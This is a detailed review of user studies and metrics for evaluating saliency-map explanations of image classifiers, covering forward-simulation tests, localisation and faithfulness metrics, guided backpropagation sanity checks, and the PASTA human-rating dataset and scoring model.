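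The same weighting makes saliency maps look good on ImageNet. The network alone scored 80.8%, people shown only its confidence scored 84.8%, and people shown the best saliency map scored 88.8%. Much of the 4-point gain from the map comes from photographs that the network classified correctly and confidently. People accepted 92% of those labels when shown only the confidence and 98% when shown Grad-CAM. Each of these figures is based on about 100 answers, so the 4-point gain is less certain than it looks.

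This problem extends beyond saliency maps. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, in which human–AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person and the AI alone. It also gives a mathematical model of one possible cause, where a person adds the AI's evidence to their own and counts any overlap twice. A map that marks a dog's face in red could have a similar effect, because the viewer has already seen the face and may take the red patch as a further reason to believe the label.

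### A map that ignores the classifier

SOD was meant as a baseline, but its results are a problem for anyone who evaluates saliency maps by localisation. Like the imagined program that finds boats, SOD finds objects without access to the classifier. On both datasets, people who used it were about as accurate as people who used Grad-CAM, and on Stanford Dogs they were 5 points more accurate than people who used EP.

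The saliency maps therefore gave people little useful information about the network beyond what a picture of the main object would have given them. This is not very surprising, because anyone who knows what lorikeets look like can decide whether the bird is one without knowing anything about the network. People can also usually find the bird themselves, so a metric that rewards outlining the object may be measuring something else that this task doesn't need.

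However, SOD users did well on Stanford Dogs apparently because they took a poor map as a sign that the network was wrong, and not because the maps outlined the dogs neatly. Nguyen and colleagues looked at wrong labels that only the SOD users had rejected, and found that the SOD maps covered the dog's whole body or marked irrelevant areas. Grad-CAM and EP often marked the face, which was more persuasive. The SOD users were often right to reject the label, but the poor map was not evidence of that, since it would have been just as poor if the network had been right.

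### Correlations with localisation scores

Nguyen and colleagues correlated team accuracy with three localisation metrics: the pointing game, IoU, and whether a box drawn around the map's marked area has an IoU above 0.5 with the annotated box. They computed the correlations across images, separately for Grad-CAM and EP, using the 150 photographs per dataset that the network had classified correctly.

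| Maps and photographs | IoU | Box overlap above 0.5 | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| EP on ImageNet, and both methods on Dogs | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |

The highest of these correlations accounts for only 5% of the variance in accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues say the deletion metric might also fail to predict team accuracy, but they did not correlate it with anything.

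The correlations are weak evidence against localisation metrics. Only about two people saw each combination of photograph and map, so the accuracy for a photograph was usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and this noise weakens any real correlation. If the photograph accounted for a fifth of the variance in individual answers, for example, even a metric that captured the photograph's effect perfectly would correlate with accuracy at only 0.58. Most people also answered correctly for these photographs, which leaves little variation to predict.

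The restriction to correctly classified photographs matters more. Nguyen and colleagues needed it because the annotated boxes surround the true object, and a photograph wrongly labelled "lorikeet" has no lorikeet to draw a box around. But when every label is right, accuracy is the share of people who accept the label. The correlations therefore show whether better-localised maps persuade people to accept correct labels. They don't show whether such maps help people catch mistakes, even though people will often want a map because they suspect one.

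### Learning to predict the classifier

A test of forward simulation depends much more on information about the model. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 online participants for such a test and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's prediction and a saliency map, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images. They did this three times, studying fifteen images in total.

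Participants did not see maps for the images they were tested on. Otherwise, a map that reveals the answer, for instance by using a different colour for each label, would get a perfect score without teaching anyone how the classifier works. Participants could look back at the images they had studied, so they did not have to rely on memory.

Colin and colleagues compared each method with a group that had studied the same images without maps. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new image, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ images with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ that of a person who studied them without maps, the usefulness of a method is

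$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

People are scored on whether they predict the classifier's output, including its mistakes, so the image's correct label doesn't affect the score. In the first session on wolves and huskies, people were right 77.6% of the time after studying Grad-CAM maps and 55.7% without maps, a ratio of 1.39. A ratio above 1 means that the maps helped. The overall score combines the three sessions.

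The first of three datasets repeated the test with huskies and wolves, using a classifier that relied on the background. The second had leaves from two plant families that people cannot easily distinguish by shape. The third had ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which ResNet-50 often confuses. The classifier was wrong on half the images of foxes and half the images of wolves and huskies, so naming the animal correctly would not help participants predict the classifier's output.

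| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image) helped significantly with the wolves and huskies. Plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The best method depends on the dataset, so a single ranking would be misleading.

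Like SOD, the control map marks conspicuous parts of the image without using the classifier. It did not help people with the wolves and huskies, while Grad-CAM raised their accuracy by a third. People needed information about the classifier for this task. If the most helpful maps marked the snow, they would have scored poorly against an outline of the animal.

These results also suggest caution about choosing methods by how their maps look. Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. On the leaf images, two of those three methods significantly improved people's predictions. People may need the fine detail of a gradient map to notice a leaf's veins or margin, which a soft Grad-CAM blob covers up.

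### Faithfulness metrics did not predict usefulness either

Colin and colleagues compared the usefulness of saliency maps with their faithfulness, measured as 1 minus the deletion score, but did not test localisation metrics. On the two datasets where maps helped, the relationship between usefulness and faithfulness was weak and possibly negative, and the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. They find this alarming because researchers use such scores to decide which methods are an improvement.

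The comparison is across only six methods per dataset, so it is weak evidence. Deletion is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, as Gomez and colleagues found, so more faithful maps might well be more useful even if maps with better deletion scores are not.

Colin and colleagues considered two other explanations for the failures. Simpler maps, as measured by how well JPEG compression shrinks them, were more useful for the wolves and huskies, but simplicity did not account for the failure on the foxes. The similarity of the two classes explained the failures better. Maps were less useful when the regions they marked looked more alike in the two classes. A map can show that the classifier used the fox's ears, but not whether it responded to their length, colour or shape. This explanation is plausible and fits the results for dog breeds, but much of the evidence comes from comparing three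 datasets that also differ in other ways.

### Recognising faces from the marked pixels

In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) compared a metric with human performance. They showed 62 online workers photographs of happy and angry faces, with only the pixels that a saliency map ranked highest left visible. The visible share rose in ten steps from 5% to 60%, and at each step the workers chose "happy", "angry" or "I don't know". The classifier had the same task with the same partly hidden faces.

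People recognised the emotion best with guided backpropagation, then with layer-wise relevance propagation, and worst with plain gradients. The gap was largest with about 15% of the pixels visible. The classifier's performance gave no stable ranking of the three methods. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that metrics computed without people do not represent what is useful to people.

Their classifier was too poor to support that conclusion. The longer version of the study, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), reports that the classifier recognised 47% of the angry faces and 67% of the happy ones. Its overall accuracy was about 59%, slightly less than it would have scored by calling every face happy. There may have been little for any saliency map to show, and one would expect an unstable ranking from such a classifier.

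The human result also reflects how legible the maps were. Workers had to recognise a face from a few pixels, and guided backpropagation presumably kept the pixels that make a face recognisable. The task never required them to predict or judge the classifier's answer.

Biessmann and Refiano found that when the classifier was wrong, workers gave the same wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods. They interpret this as people following the algorithm too readily. However, the workers did not see the classifier's prediction, and they chose "I don't know" less often with guided backpropagation, which allows for more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

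### What later studies add

All of these experiments used old networks. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 date from 2015, and InceptionV1, which classified the wolves and huskies, dates from 2014. Newer classifiers make fewer mistakes and probably different ones, so the percentages may not hold for them. The reasons an outline can fail to help people depend less on which network is used.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) reused the forward simulation test on explanations that split a prediction into visual concepts, each with example image patches and its own heatmap. For example, when a network labelled an astronaut "shovel", the method attributed this to dirt and to ski trousers, which people often wear when shovelling snow. The concepts show what the network detected, which an ordinary saliency map does not, and they significantly improved people's predictions in two of the three scenarios.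 Several of the researchers had also worked on the original test, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

Newer studies of team accuracy use other tasks and do not settle the matter. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts with concept-based explanations were right 75% of the time, and 81.7% when they also had saliency maps. The sample was small, and the p-value was 0.09 even with a one-tailed test, which only looks for an improvement. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), the evidence that explanations help users is still mixed.

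None of the saliency map experiments described above measured which maps people preferred, so they cannot show whether people prefer the maps that help them. A medical study suggests that what people prefer can differ from what helps them. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), participants decided whether a program had aligned two medical images correctly, with help from an AI that judged the alignment. They rated the AI higher for trust and helpfulness when it came with explanations, but they often failed to overrule it when it was wrong.

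## One experiment with metrics, opinions and task performance

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared metrics, opinions and task performance in one experiment. They made saliency maps of the same photographs with Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, and computed seven metrics for the maps. They also asked participants how satisfied they were with the maps and how much they trusted them, and tested how well participants could judge the classifier.

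### How guided backpropagation works

To find out how each pixel affects a class score, a program can work backwards through the network from the score to the pixels, one layer at a time. On the way it passes through many ReLU functions. Let $x$ be the value that entered a ReLU when the network processed the photograph, and $R$ the gradient that reaches this ReLU on the way back. The ordinary gradient passes $R$ on wherever $x$ was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added the condition that $R$ must be positive too:

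$$R' = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } x > 0 \text{ and } R > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The method therefore discards every signal that would lower the score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out that the method can miss parts of a picture that count against the class.

Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer and produces a blurry region, while LIME highlights whole patches of the image. Guided backpropagation goes back to the input pixels, so its maps show fine lines along the object's edges, like a pencil drawing.

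There are good reasons to doubt that such a drawing shows what the classifier used. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a simple network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the photograph, whichever class the map is computed for. With a trained VGG-16 and a photograph of a cat, the map barely changed when they computed it for other classes. This fits the earlier result that workers did worse than chance at telling which of two objects a guided backpropagation map was for.

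In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, although the network had lost everything it had learned. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no classifier. Grad-CAM passed the test, though its maps also stayed close to the originals by one of the similarity measures.

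### Participants and task

Kares and colleagues recruited graduates in information or communication technology through Prolific and kept 168 of them. About half had no experience with saliency maps. Each participant saw maps from only one method. The published confidence intervals imply groups of about 47 people for Grad-CAM, 50 for guided backpropagation and 69 for LIME.

The classifier was ResNet-50. In each of 12 trials, participants saw three photographs of one ImageNet class, with their saliency maps, and estimated what percentage of that class the network labels correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs of the class it would label correctly. The two measures of ability are the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, and the share of wrong predictions about individual photographs.

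After the trials, participants rated statements from 1 to 5. Eight statements measured satisfaction with the explanations, for example whether the maps were useful for evaluating the classifier. Three measured trust in the maps, three measured trust in the classifier, and ten measured whether the classifier seemed trustworthy, mostly in terms of competence and transparency.

Kares and colleagues told participants that the classifier is probably working well if the map highlights an animal's distinctive features, and may perform poorly if it highlights something else. The comprehension check included a question on this rule, and people who failed the check twice could not take part. Participants thus learned to treat overlap with the object as a sign of a good classifier. The rule helps people spot a classifier that mistakes huskies for wolves because of snow, but it would lead them to underrate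 one that reliably recognises boats by the water.

### Seven metrics, one of them for localisation

Energy share, which Kares and colleagues computed with annotated boxes, is the only localisation metric of the seven. The other six use no annotation.

Deletion, insertion and monotonicity are meant to capture faithfulness. Monotonicity is the correlation between the map's values and the class probability as pixels are put back. Average sensitivity, which is meant to capture robustness, measures how much the map changes when the photograph changes slightly, and lower values are better.

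The last two, entropy and sparseness, are meant to capture how concise a map is. If $p_i$ is the fraction of the map's total score that falls on pixel $i$, out of $d$ pixels, the entropy in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i$$

Sparseness is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) defines it by sorting the fractions from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest:

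$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{(k)}\,\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

On a 4 × 4 grid, a map with its whole score in one cell has an entropy of 0 and a Gini index of 0.94. A map with the same score in every cell has an entropy of 2.77 and a Gini index of 0. A concise map therefore has low entropy and high sparseness.

Kares and colleagues counted low sparseness as good, which appears to be a mistake. They computed the metric with Quantus, a software library whose documentation defines sparseness as a Gini index and lists higher scores as better. Their averages also fit this reading, because the three methods rank in exactly the reverse order on sparseness and entropy. The two metrics, which measure the same property, agree once the direction is corrected, though Kares and colleagues took them to disagree.

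### Results

The table gives each method's average, with the best value for each metric and ability measure in bold. The numbers in brackets are effect sizes compared with Grad-CAM (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation among participants). These are calculated from the published confidence intervals and p-values. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. The metrics have no effect sizes because only their averages are available.

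| Yardstick | Measure | Better | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric: localisation | Energy share | higher | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |
| Metric: faithfulness | Insertion | higher | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Metric: faithfulness | Deletion | lower | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Metric: faithfulness | Monotonicity | higher | 0.73 | **0.83** | 0.49 |
| Metric: conciseness | Entropy | lower | 10.49 | **9.30** | 10.11 |
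| Metric: conciseness | Sparseness | higher (corrected) | 0.43 | **0.81** | 0.56 |
| Metric: robustness | Average sensitivity | lower | 0.910 | 1.673 | **0.901** |
| Opinion | Satisfaction (1–5) | higher | 3.98 | 3.91 (−0.1) | 3.87 (−0.2) |
| Opinion | Trust in the maps (1–5) | higher | 3.35 | 3.34 (0.0) | 3.41 (0.1) |
| Opinion | Trust in the classifier (1–5) | higher | 3.22 | 3.19 (0.0) | 3.27 (0.1) |
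| Opinion | Classifier's trustworthiness (1–5) | higher | 3.74 | 3.67 (−0.1) | 3.56 (−0.3) |
| Ability | Gap in accuracy estimates (points) | lower | **18.1** | 20.3 (0.4) | 21.3 (0.6) |
| Ability | Wrong predictions | lower | **37%** | 39% (0.3) | 40% (0.5) |

Guided backpropagation was best on four of the seven metrics by the paper's count, or five once the direction of sparseness is corrected. Participants did best with Grad-CAM. Its advantage over LIME was significant on both ability measures, but its advantage over guided backpropagation was significant only for the accuracy estimates (p = 0.03), not for predictions about single photographs (p = 0.12). The main finding, that the method with the best metric results was not the most useful to people, therefore depends largely on a difference of 2.2 percentage points.

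Kares and colleagues acknowledge that the display could partly explain Grad-CAM's lead. Participants saw the photograph clearly behind a Grad-CAM map, faintly behind a LIME map and not at all behind a guided backpropagation map. The original photograph appeared directly above each map, but participants still had to match the two by eye.

It is also unclear whether any of the maps helped, since no group worked without them. ResNet-50 labels roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the test photographs were typical, a participant who answered "correct" every time would have been wrong on about 25% of them, compared with error rates of 37% to 40% in the experiment.

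### No clear difference in opinions

None of the four opinion scales differed significantly between any two methods. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had registered a prediction that guided backpropagation would do best on both opinions and abilities, reasoning that human perception favours edges over surfaces. They later replaced the prediction with open questions because they found the research on perception less clear than they had thought. The results did not support the prediction for either opinions or abilities.

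The null result on opinions rules out only large differences. Average satisfaction with guided backpropagation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.30 points lower to 0.17 points higher than with Grad-CAM. With groups of this size, the experiment would miss an effect on satisfaction of 0.4, like the one found for accuracy estimates, about half the time.

The planned sample also seems to have been too small for its stated purpose. Kares and colleagues aimed for 174 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium effect (*f* = 0.175, where *f* measures how far apart the group averages are). A standard calculation for three groups shows that this would take about 320 people, and that 174 give only a slightly better than even chance of detecting such an effect.

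More importantly for the question of preference, participants in this experiment could not compare methods. Kares and colleagues cite a study by Khadivpour and others in which people ranked the methods and preferred Grad-CAM to LIME, and they suggest that the difference in measurement may explain the different result. That seems likely, because the similar ratings in their experiment are compatible with a strong preference among people who see the maps side by side.

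People who got more than a third of their predictions wrong also gave fairly high ratings. Satisfaction averaged nearly 4 out of 5, and after the practice trials 96% of participants agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with the maps.

### Single metrics and abilities

Kares and colleagues also tested whether participants estimated the network's accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. They averaged each metric over the three maps in a trial and ran 21 analyses, one for each combination of metric and method. Twelve associations were significant. In the table, "smaller" means that better scores went with smaller errors, and a dash means no significant association.

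| Metric | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy share | smaller | smaller | – |
| Deletion | – | smaller | smaller |
| Sparseness (corrected) | – | smaller | smaller |
| Entropy | larger | smaller | – |
| Insertion | – | – | larger |
| Monotonicity | – | larger | – |
| Average sensitivity | larger | – | larger |

With sparseness corrected, seven of the twelve associations run in the expected direction, compared with five in the paper. Kares and colleagues single out energy share as perhaps the best stand-in for user performance. A rise of 0.1 in energy share went with estimates that were 1.4 points closer to the truth for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points closer for guided backpropagation. This is more encouraging for localisation metrics than the near-zero correlations with team accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues found for most of their maps. (Kares and colleagues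 contrast it with the work of Colin and colleagues instead, but that study tested faithfulness and not localisation.)

The associations are much less certain than the p-values suggest, because there were only 12 classes, so each metric has only 12 values per method however many people took part. The analysis accounted for differences in ability between participants but not for differences in difficulty between classes. If people happened to estimate the accuracy for ostriches well, any metric that was high for ostriches would appear to predict good estimates. The analysis found 12 significant results out of 21, in both directions, which is about what one might expect even if most of the metrics had no bearing on ability.

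The rule in the instructions could also explain the result for energy share. Participants had learned to guess that the network was accurate when they saw a map centred on the object. ResNet-50 is accurate for most classes, so high guesses would tend to be closer to the truth. Energy share could then correlate with better estimates even if the maps contained no information about which classes the network misclassifies more often.

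Even taken at face value, the association would not help anyone choose a method. Across images, a higher energy share went with better estimates within Grad-CAM and within guided backpropagation. But of the three methods, Grad-CAM had the lowest energy share and the best estimates. This comparison across methods is very weak because it has three data points and a range of only 0.39 to 0.44.

### Whether the yardsticks complement each other

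Kares and colleagues conclude that metrics and user studies complement each other and that these metrics cannot replace user studies. The second claim is a reasonable caution against choosing a method for users based on these seven metrics. But the experiment can't show that metrics fail in general. With three methods, two unrelated rankings would have different winners two times out of three, so finding different winners is weak evidence about how metrics and abilities are related.

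The winner also depends on the choice of metrics. Of the seven, three measure faithfulness, two measure conciseness and one measures localisation, so counting wins gives localisation little weight. Kares and colleagues note that Grad-CAM won earlier comparisons that used other sets of metrics.

Disagreement between the measures is not enough to show that they complement each other, because a worthless metric would also disagree with how well people perform the task. The metrics add something only if they measure a property that matters and that user studies miss. Faithfulness is the obvious candidate. Kares and colleagues therefore suggest that guided backpropagation may suit regulatory audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive.

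That suggestion looks wrong. An auditor needs a map that depends on the network, and Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map after the network's weights are randomised. None of the seven metrics tests whether a map depends on the weights. A map that only traces edges may even score well on some of them for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Objects in photographs often have sharper edges than their backgrounds, which would raise the energy share, and blacking out those edges could make an object hard for any network to recognise, which would improve the deletion score.

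Kares and colleagues recommend a structured assessment such as a saliency card, a standard form that documents a method's properties. *Saliency Cards* (2022) treats sensitivity to changes in the model as an attribute separate from how people perceive the map. Adding a test of this sensitivity to the seven metrics would count against the method that scored best on most of them.

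## A scoring model trained on 633,000 ratings of explanations

User studies are slow, and each new saliency method needs another one. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid repeating them by collecting a large set of ratings and training a model to predict how people would rate new explanations. They call the ratings the PASTA dataset and the model's prediction the PASTA-score. The first version of the dataset covered 100 images, and a later revision covered 1,000.

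### Six questions about each explanation

The 1,000 images come in equal parts from four datasets, which show indoor scenes with labels such as "home or hotel", objects and animals, cats with dogs and cars, and monuments in four architectural styles. Of the 20 explanation methods, 14 produce saliency maps. The other six produce concept lists, which rank things like "muzzle" or "pointed arch" by their importance for the label. Pairing the methods with different classifiers gave 46 combinations, and annotators rated explanations from about 21 of them for each image. Five people rated each of the 21,100 explanations on six questions, giving 633,000 ratings.

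All the ratings came from 24 people aged 19 to 37, who lived in India and had some training in deep learning and explanation methods. Each must have given about 26,000 ratings on average, covering some 4,400 explanations. The paper gives 147 explanations per person, which is far too few to produce this total. Because the group was small and fairly uniform, the average ratings may reflect its particular tastes.

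For every explanation, annotators saw the image and the predicted label, and answered each question on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Question | Sense | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Does this match how I would explain the label? | Plausibility |
| Q2 | Can the explanation be trusted overall? | Trust |
| Q3 | Is it easy to understand? | Clarity |
| Q4 | Could many people understand it, whatever their age, gender, country or culture? | Clarity to others |
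| Q5 | How much did it change after a slight change to the image that left the label the same? | Stability (low is good) |
| Q6 | How much did it change after a strong change to the image that altered the label? | Response to a new label (high is good) |

The results are ratings of single explanations, not choices between them, although Kazmierczak and colleagues call them human preferences. The ratings don't measure faithfulness, because annotators had no way of knowing what the classifier had used.

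The question about trust added almost no information to the one about plausibility. For every combination of method and classifier, the average answers to Q1 and Q2 are within 0.02 points of each other. Annotators apparently trusted an explanation to the extent that it matched their own. The procedure may have encouraged this, because before rating anything they had to describe and box the parts of the image they would rely on themselves. Alternatively, annotators with thousands of explanations to rate may have simply given the same answer to both questions.

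Explanations averaged about 3.45 on the two clarity questions, 2.83 on Q1 and 2.82 on Q2. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that current methods are better at producing clear pictures than at conveying the model's behaviour. The ratings can't establish that, because even a faithful map for the classifier that recognises boats by the water should get a low rating on Q1.

### Which explanations people rated highly

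Kazmierczak and colleagues report that people prefer saliency maps to concept lists, but their averages for individual methods hardly support this. On Q1, the 38 combinations that produce saliency maps and the eight that produce concept lists both average 2.8. On Q3, the maps lead by less than 0.1. They also note that only two of the 11 combinations most popular with annotators use concepts, but concept lists make up almost the same share of the whole set. Weighting the combinations by how often annotators saw them might give the maps a somewhat larger lead. Even so, this would compare explanations of different classifiers, because most of the concept lists come from models that predict concepts first and then the label.

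People also rated maps made for ResNet50 higher than maps made for two transformer models, ViT-B and CLIP. Transformers divide the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, instead of sliding filters across it. ViT-B is a standard transformer, and CLIP was trained on images and their captions. The table gives average ratings on Q1 for some of the methods.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CLIP |
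|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 3.50 | 2.28 | – |
| Deep feature factorisation | 3.41 | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| EigenCAM | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| EigenGradCAM | 3.09 | 2.00 | 2.73 |
| SHAP | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
| Average of all saliency methods | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

ResNet50's advantage depends on the explanation method. LIME and SHAP, which need only a classifier's inputs and outputs, got higher ratings on the transformers than on ResNet50. The methods that did much worse on the transformers, such as Grad-CAM, read the network's internal layers, and researchers designed most of them for convolutional networks. Kazmierczak and colleagues suspect this kind of bias towards ResNet50. The low ratings for transformers therefore probably reflect the quality of the maps more than how the models classify images.

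FullGrad, which adds up gradients from the input and all the intermediate layers, has the highest rating of all 46 combinations when used on ResNet50, but it is among the worst on ViT-B. Deep feature factorisation and EigenCAM did well on all three classifiers. Both break the network's internal features down into a few dominant patterns, which probably removes distracting specks.

EigenCAM's success is a reason to doubt that these ratings measure explanation quality. The method highlights the strongest pattern in the last layer's feature maps and ignores the class scores, so its map would be the same for any label. EigenGradCAM also uses the gradient of the class score, but people rated it lower on all three classifiers, by more than a point on ViT-B. EigenCAM's maps contained less information about the prediction, and people presumably preferred them because they looked cleaner.

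The paper's summary also names LIME and SHAP as favourites. Both are often among individual annotators' highest-rated techniques, but LIME's average rating of 2.75 is below the average for all explanations.

### Correlations with existing metrics

The appendix correlates the ratings of saliency maps with metrics for faithfulness, robustness and conciseness. The faithfulness metric combines two tests. One disturbs the pixels that the map calls unimportant and measures the average change in the classifier's confidence, $\Delta_{\text{unimp}}$. The other disturbs the important pixels and measures $\Delta_{\text{imp}}$. A faithful map should have a small first change and a large second one:

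$$s = e^{-\Delta_{\text{unimp}}}, \qquad n = 1 - e^{-\Delta_{\text{imp}}}, \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \frac{2sn}{s+n}$$

The result depends on how the pixels are disturbed, so Kazmierczak and colleagues tried black patches, two kinds of noise, and ROAD, a more elaborate replacement method. Their robustness metric, maximum sensitivity, is the largest change in the map when noise is added to the image, so lower values are better. Sparseness is again measured with the Gini index.

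| Metric | Q1, linear correlation | Q1, rank correlation | Q3, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness with ROAD | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness with black patches | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Faithfulness with uniform noise | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Maximum sensitivity, uniform noise | −0.26 | −0.33 | −0.19 |
| Maximum sensitivity, Gaussian noise | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Sparseness | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.08 |

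The paper says that none of the metrics correlates significantly with the ratings. This is wrong in the statistical sense, because there are so many ratings that nearly all the correlations with Q1 have tiny p-values. But most are too weak to be useful. Faithfulness accounts for at most about 1% of the variance in ratings.

These correlations are hard to interpret because they pool all images, methods and classifiers. For example, maps for ViT-B tend to be less stable and less liked than maps for ResNet50, which alone would produce a negative correlation between sensitivity and ratings. Pooling can also hide a disagreement between a metric and the ratings. Average ROAD faithfulness scores are 0.11 to 0.15 for ResNet50 and 0.02 for the transformers, and ResNet50 also has higher ratings. This should raise the correlation between faithfulness and ratings, yet that correlation is close to zero.

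For ResNet50, ranking the methods by faithfulness nearly reverses their ranking by ratings. FullGrad and deep feature factorisation have the highest ratings and are among the three methods with the lowest faithfulness, at 0.11, while LIME has the highest faithfulness and the lowest rating. Across the 13 methods, the correlation between average faithfulness and average rating is about −0.8, or −0.6 without LIME. The differences in faithfulness are tiny compared with the variation between images, so this is only a tentative warning.

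The negative correlation with sparseness means people rated more concentrated maps slightly lower, which fits their dislike of missing regions in the animal photographs.

None of these metrics measures localisation, but another analysis in the appendix comes close. It adds up each map's values inside the boxes that annotators drew around the parts they found helpful. This sum did not correlate with the ratings, although Q1 asks whether the explanation matches the annotator's own. The map's total, the sum outside the boxes and the entropy all showed some correlation. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that annotators paid attention to the background and overlooked details inside the boxes. However, the sum inside a box also depends on the size of the box and on how widely the map spreads. Dividing it by the map's total would have given the energy share, a proper localisation metric, but the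 paper does not report how that share correlates with the ratings.

### How the score predicts a rating

The PASTA-score imitates an annotator in four steps:

1. A program lays the saliency map over the image as a heatmap, much as annotators saw it.
2. The image encoder of a vision-language model, a model trained on both pictures and text, turns this overlay into a list of numbers. The encoder stays fixed throughout.
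3. The program appends the predicted label to the list.
4. A small neural network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 64 units, turns the list into a predicted rating.

For a concept list, the program writes the 15 most important concepts as a sentence and uses the text encoder instead, so both kinds of explanation are scored on the same scale.

Only the small network learns from the ratings. Its target $m_k$ for explanation $k$ is the most common of the five ratings, and its prediction is $\hat{m}_k$. Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

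$$L = L_s + 0.001\,L_{\text{mse}} + 0.01\,L_r$$

$L_s$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual ratings, so doubling all the predictions doesn't change it. $L_{\text{mse}}$, the average squared error, keeps the predictions on the right scale. $L_r$ penalises pairs of explanations that the network puts in the wrong order.

This procedure does not examine the classifier, so two classifiers that give a picture the same label and the same map get the same score, even if one relied on the boat and the other on the water. The scoring model inherits this limitation from the human ratings it imitates.

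### How well it predicts

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the score only on explanations whose image and combination of method and classifier were both absent from the training set. They write that no method appears in both the training and the test set. But according to the appendix, they split the 46 combinations, not the 20 methods, so the network could have trained on Grad-CAM maps of ResNet50 and been tested on Grad-CAM maps of ViT-B.

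The table shows rank correlations with the most common rating for the model version that uses the SigLIP encoder and for a randomly chosen annotator.

| Question | PASTA-score | One annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Q1, matches my own explanation | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Q2, can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Q3, easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Q4, understandable to many | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Q5, change after a slight disturbance | 0.21 | 0.85 |
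| Q6, change after a strong disturbance | 0.20 | 0.79 |

On Q1, the score is clearly better than the existing metrics but clearly worse than a person. Its average squared error is 0.99, so it is typically off by about one point on a five-point scale. It is barely usable on the other questions, except Q2.

The figure of 0.84 overstates how well the annotators agree, though, because it compares one annotator with the most common of five ratings, one of which is the annotator's own. Even if all five people rated at random, each would correlate at about 0.3 with the most common rating. Comparing each annotator with the other four would give a fairer target, lower than 0.84 by an unknown amount.

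Two of the paper's control experiments suggest that the score relies on fairly superficial cues. Leaving out the predicted label lowered the correlation on Q1 only from 0.501 to 0.497, although the question is about explaining that label. The drop may be small only because the label is often obvious from the picture, but the network may also have learned mainly what a pleasing heatmap looks like. A support vector machine matched the small network's correlation of 0.501 with a slightly smaller error, so the score's accuracy seems to come mostly from the encoder.

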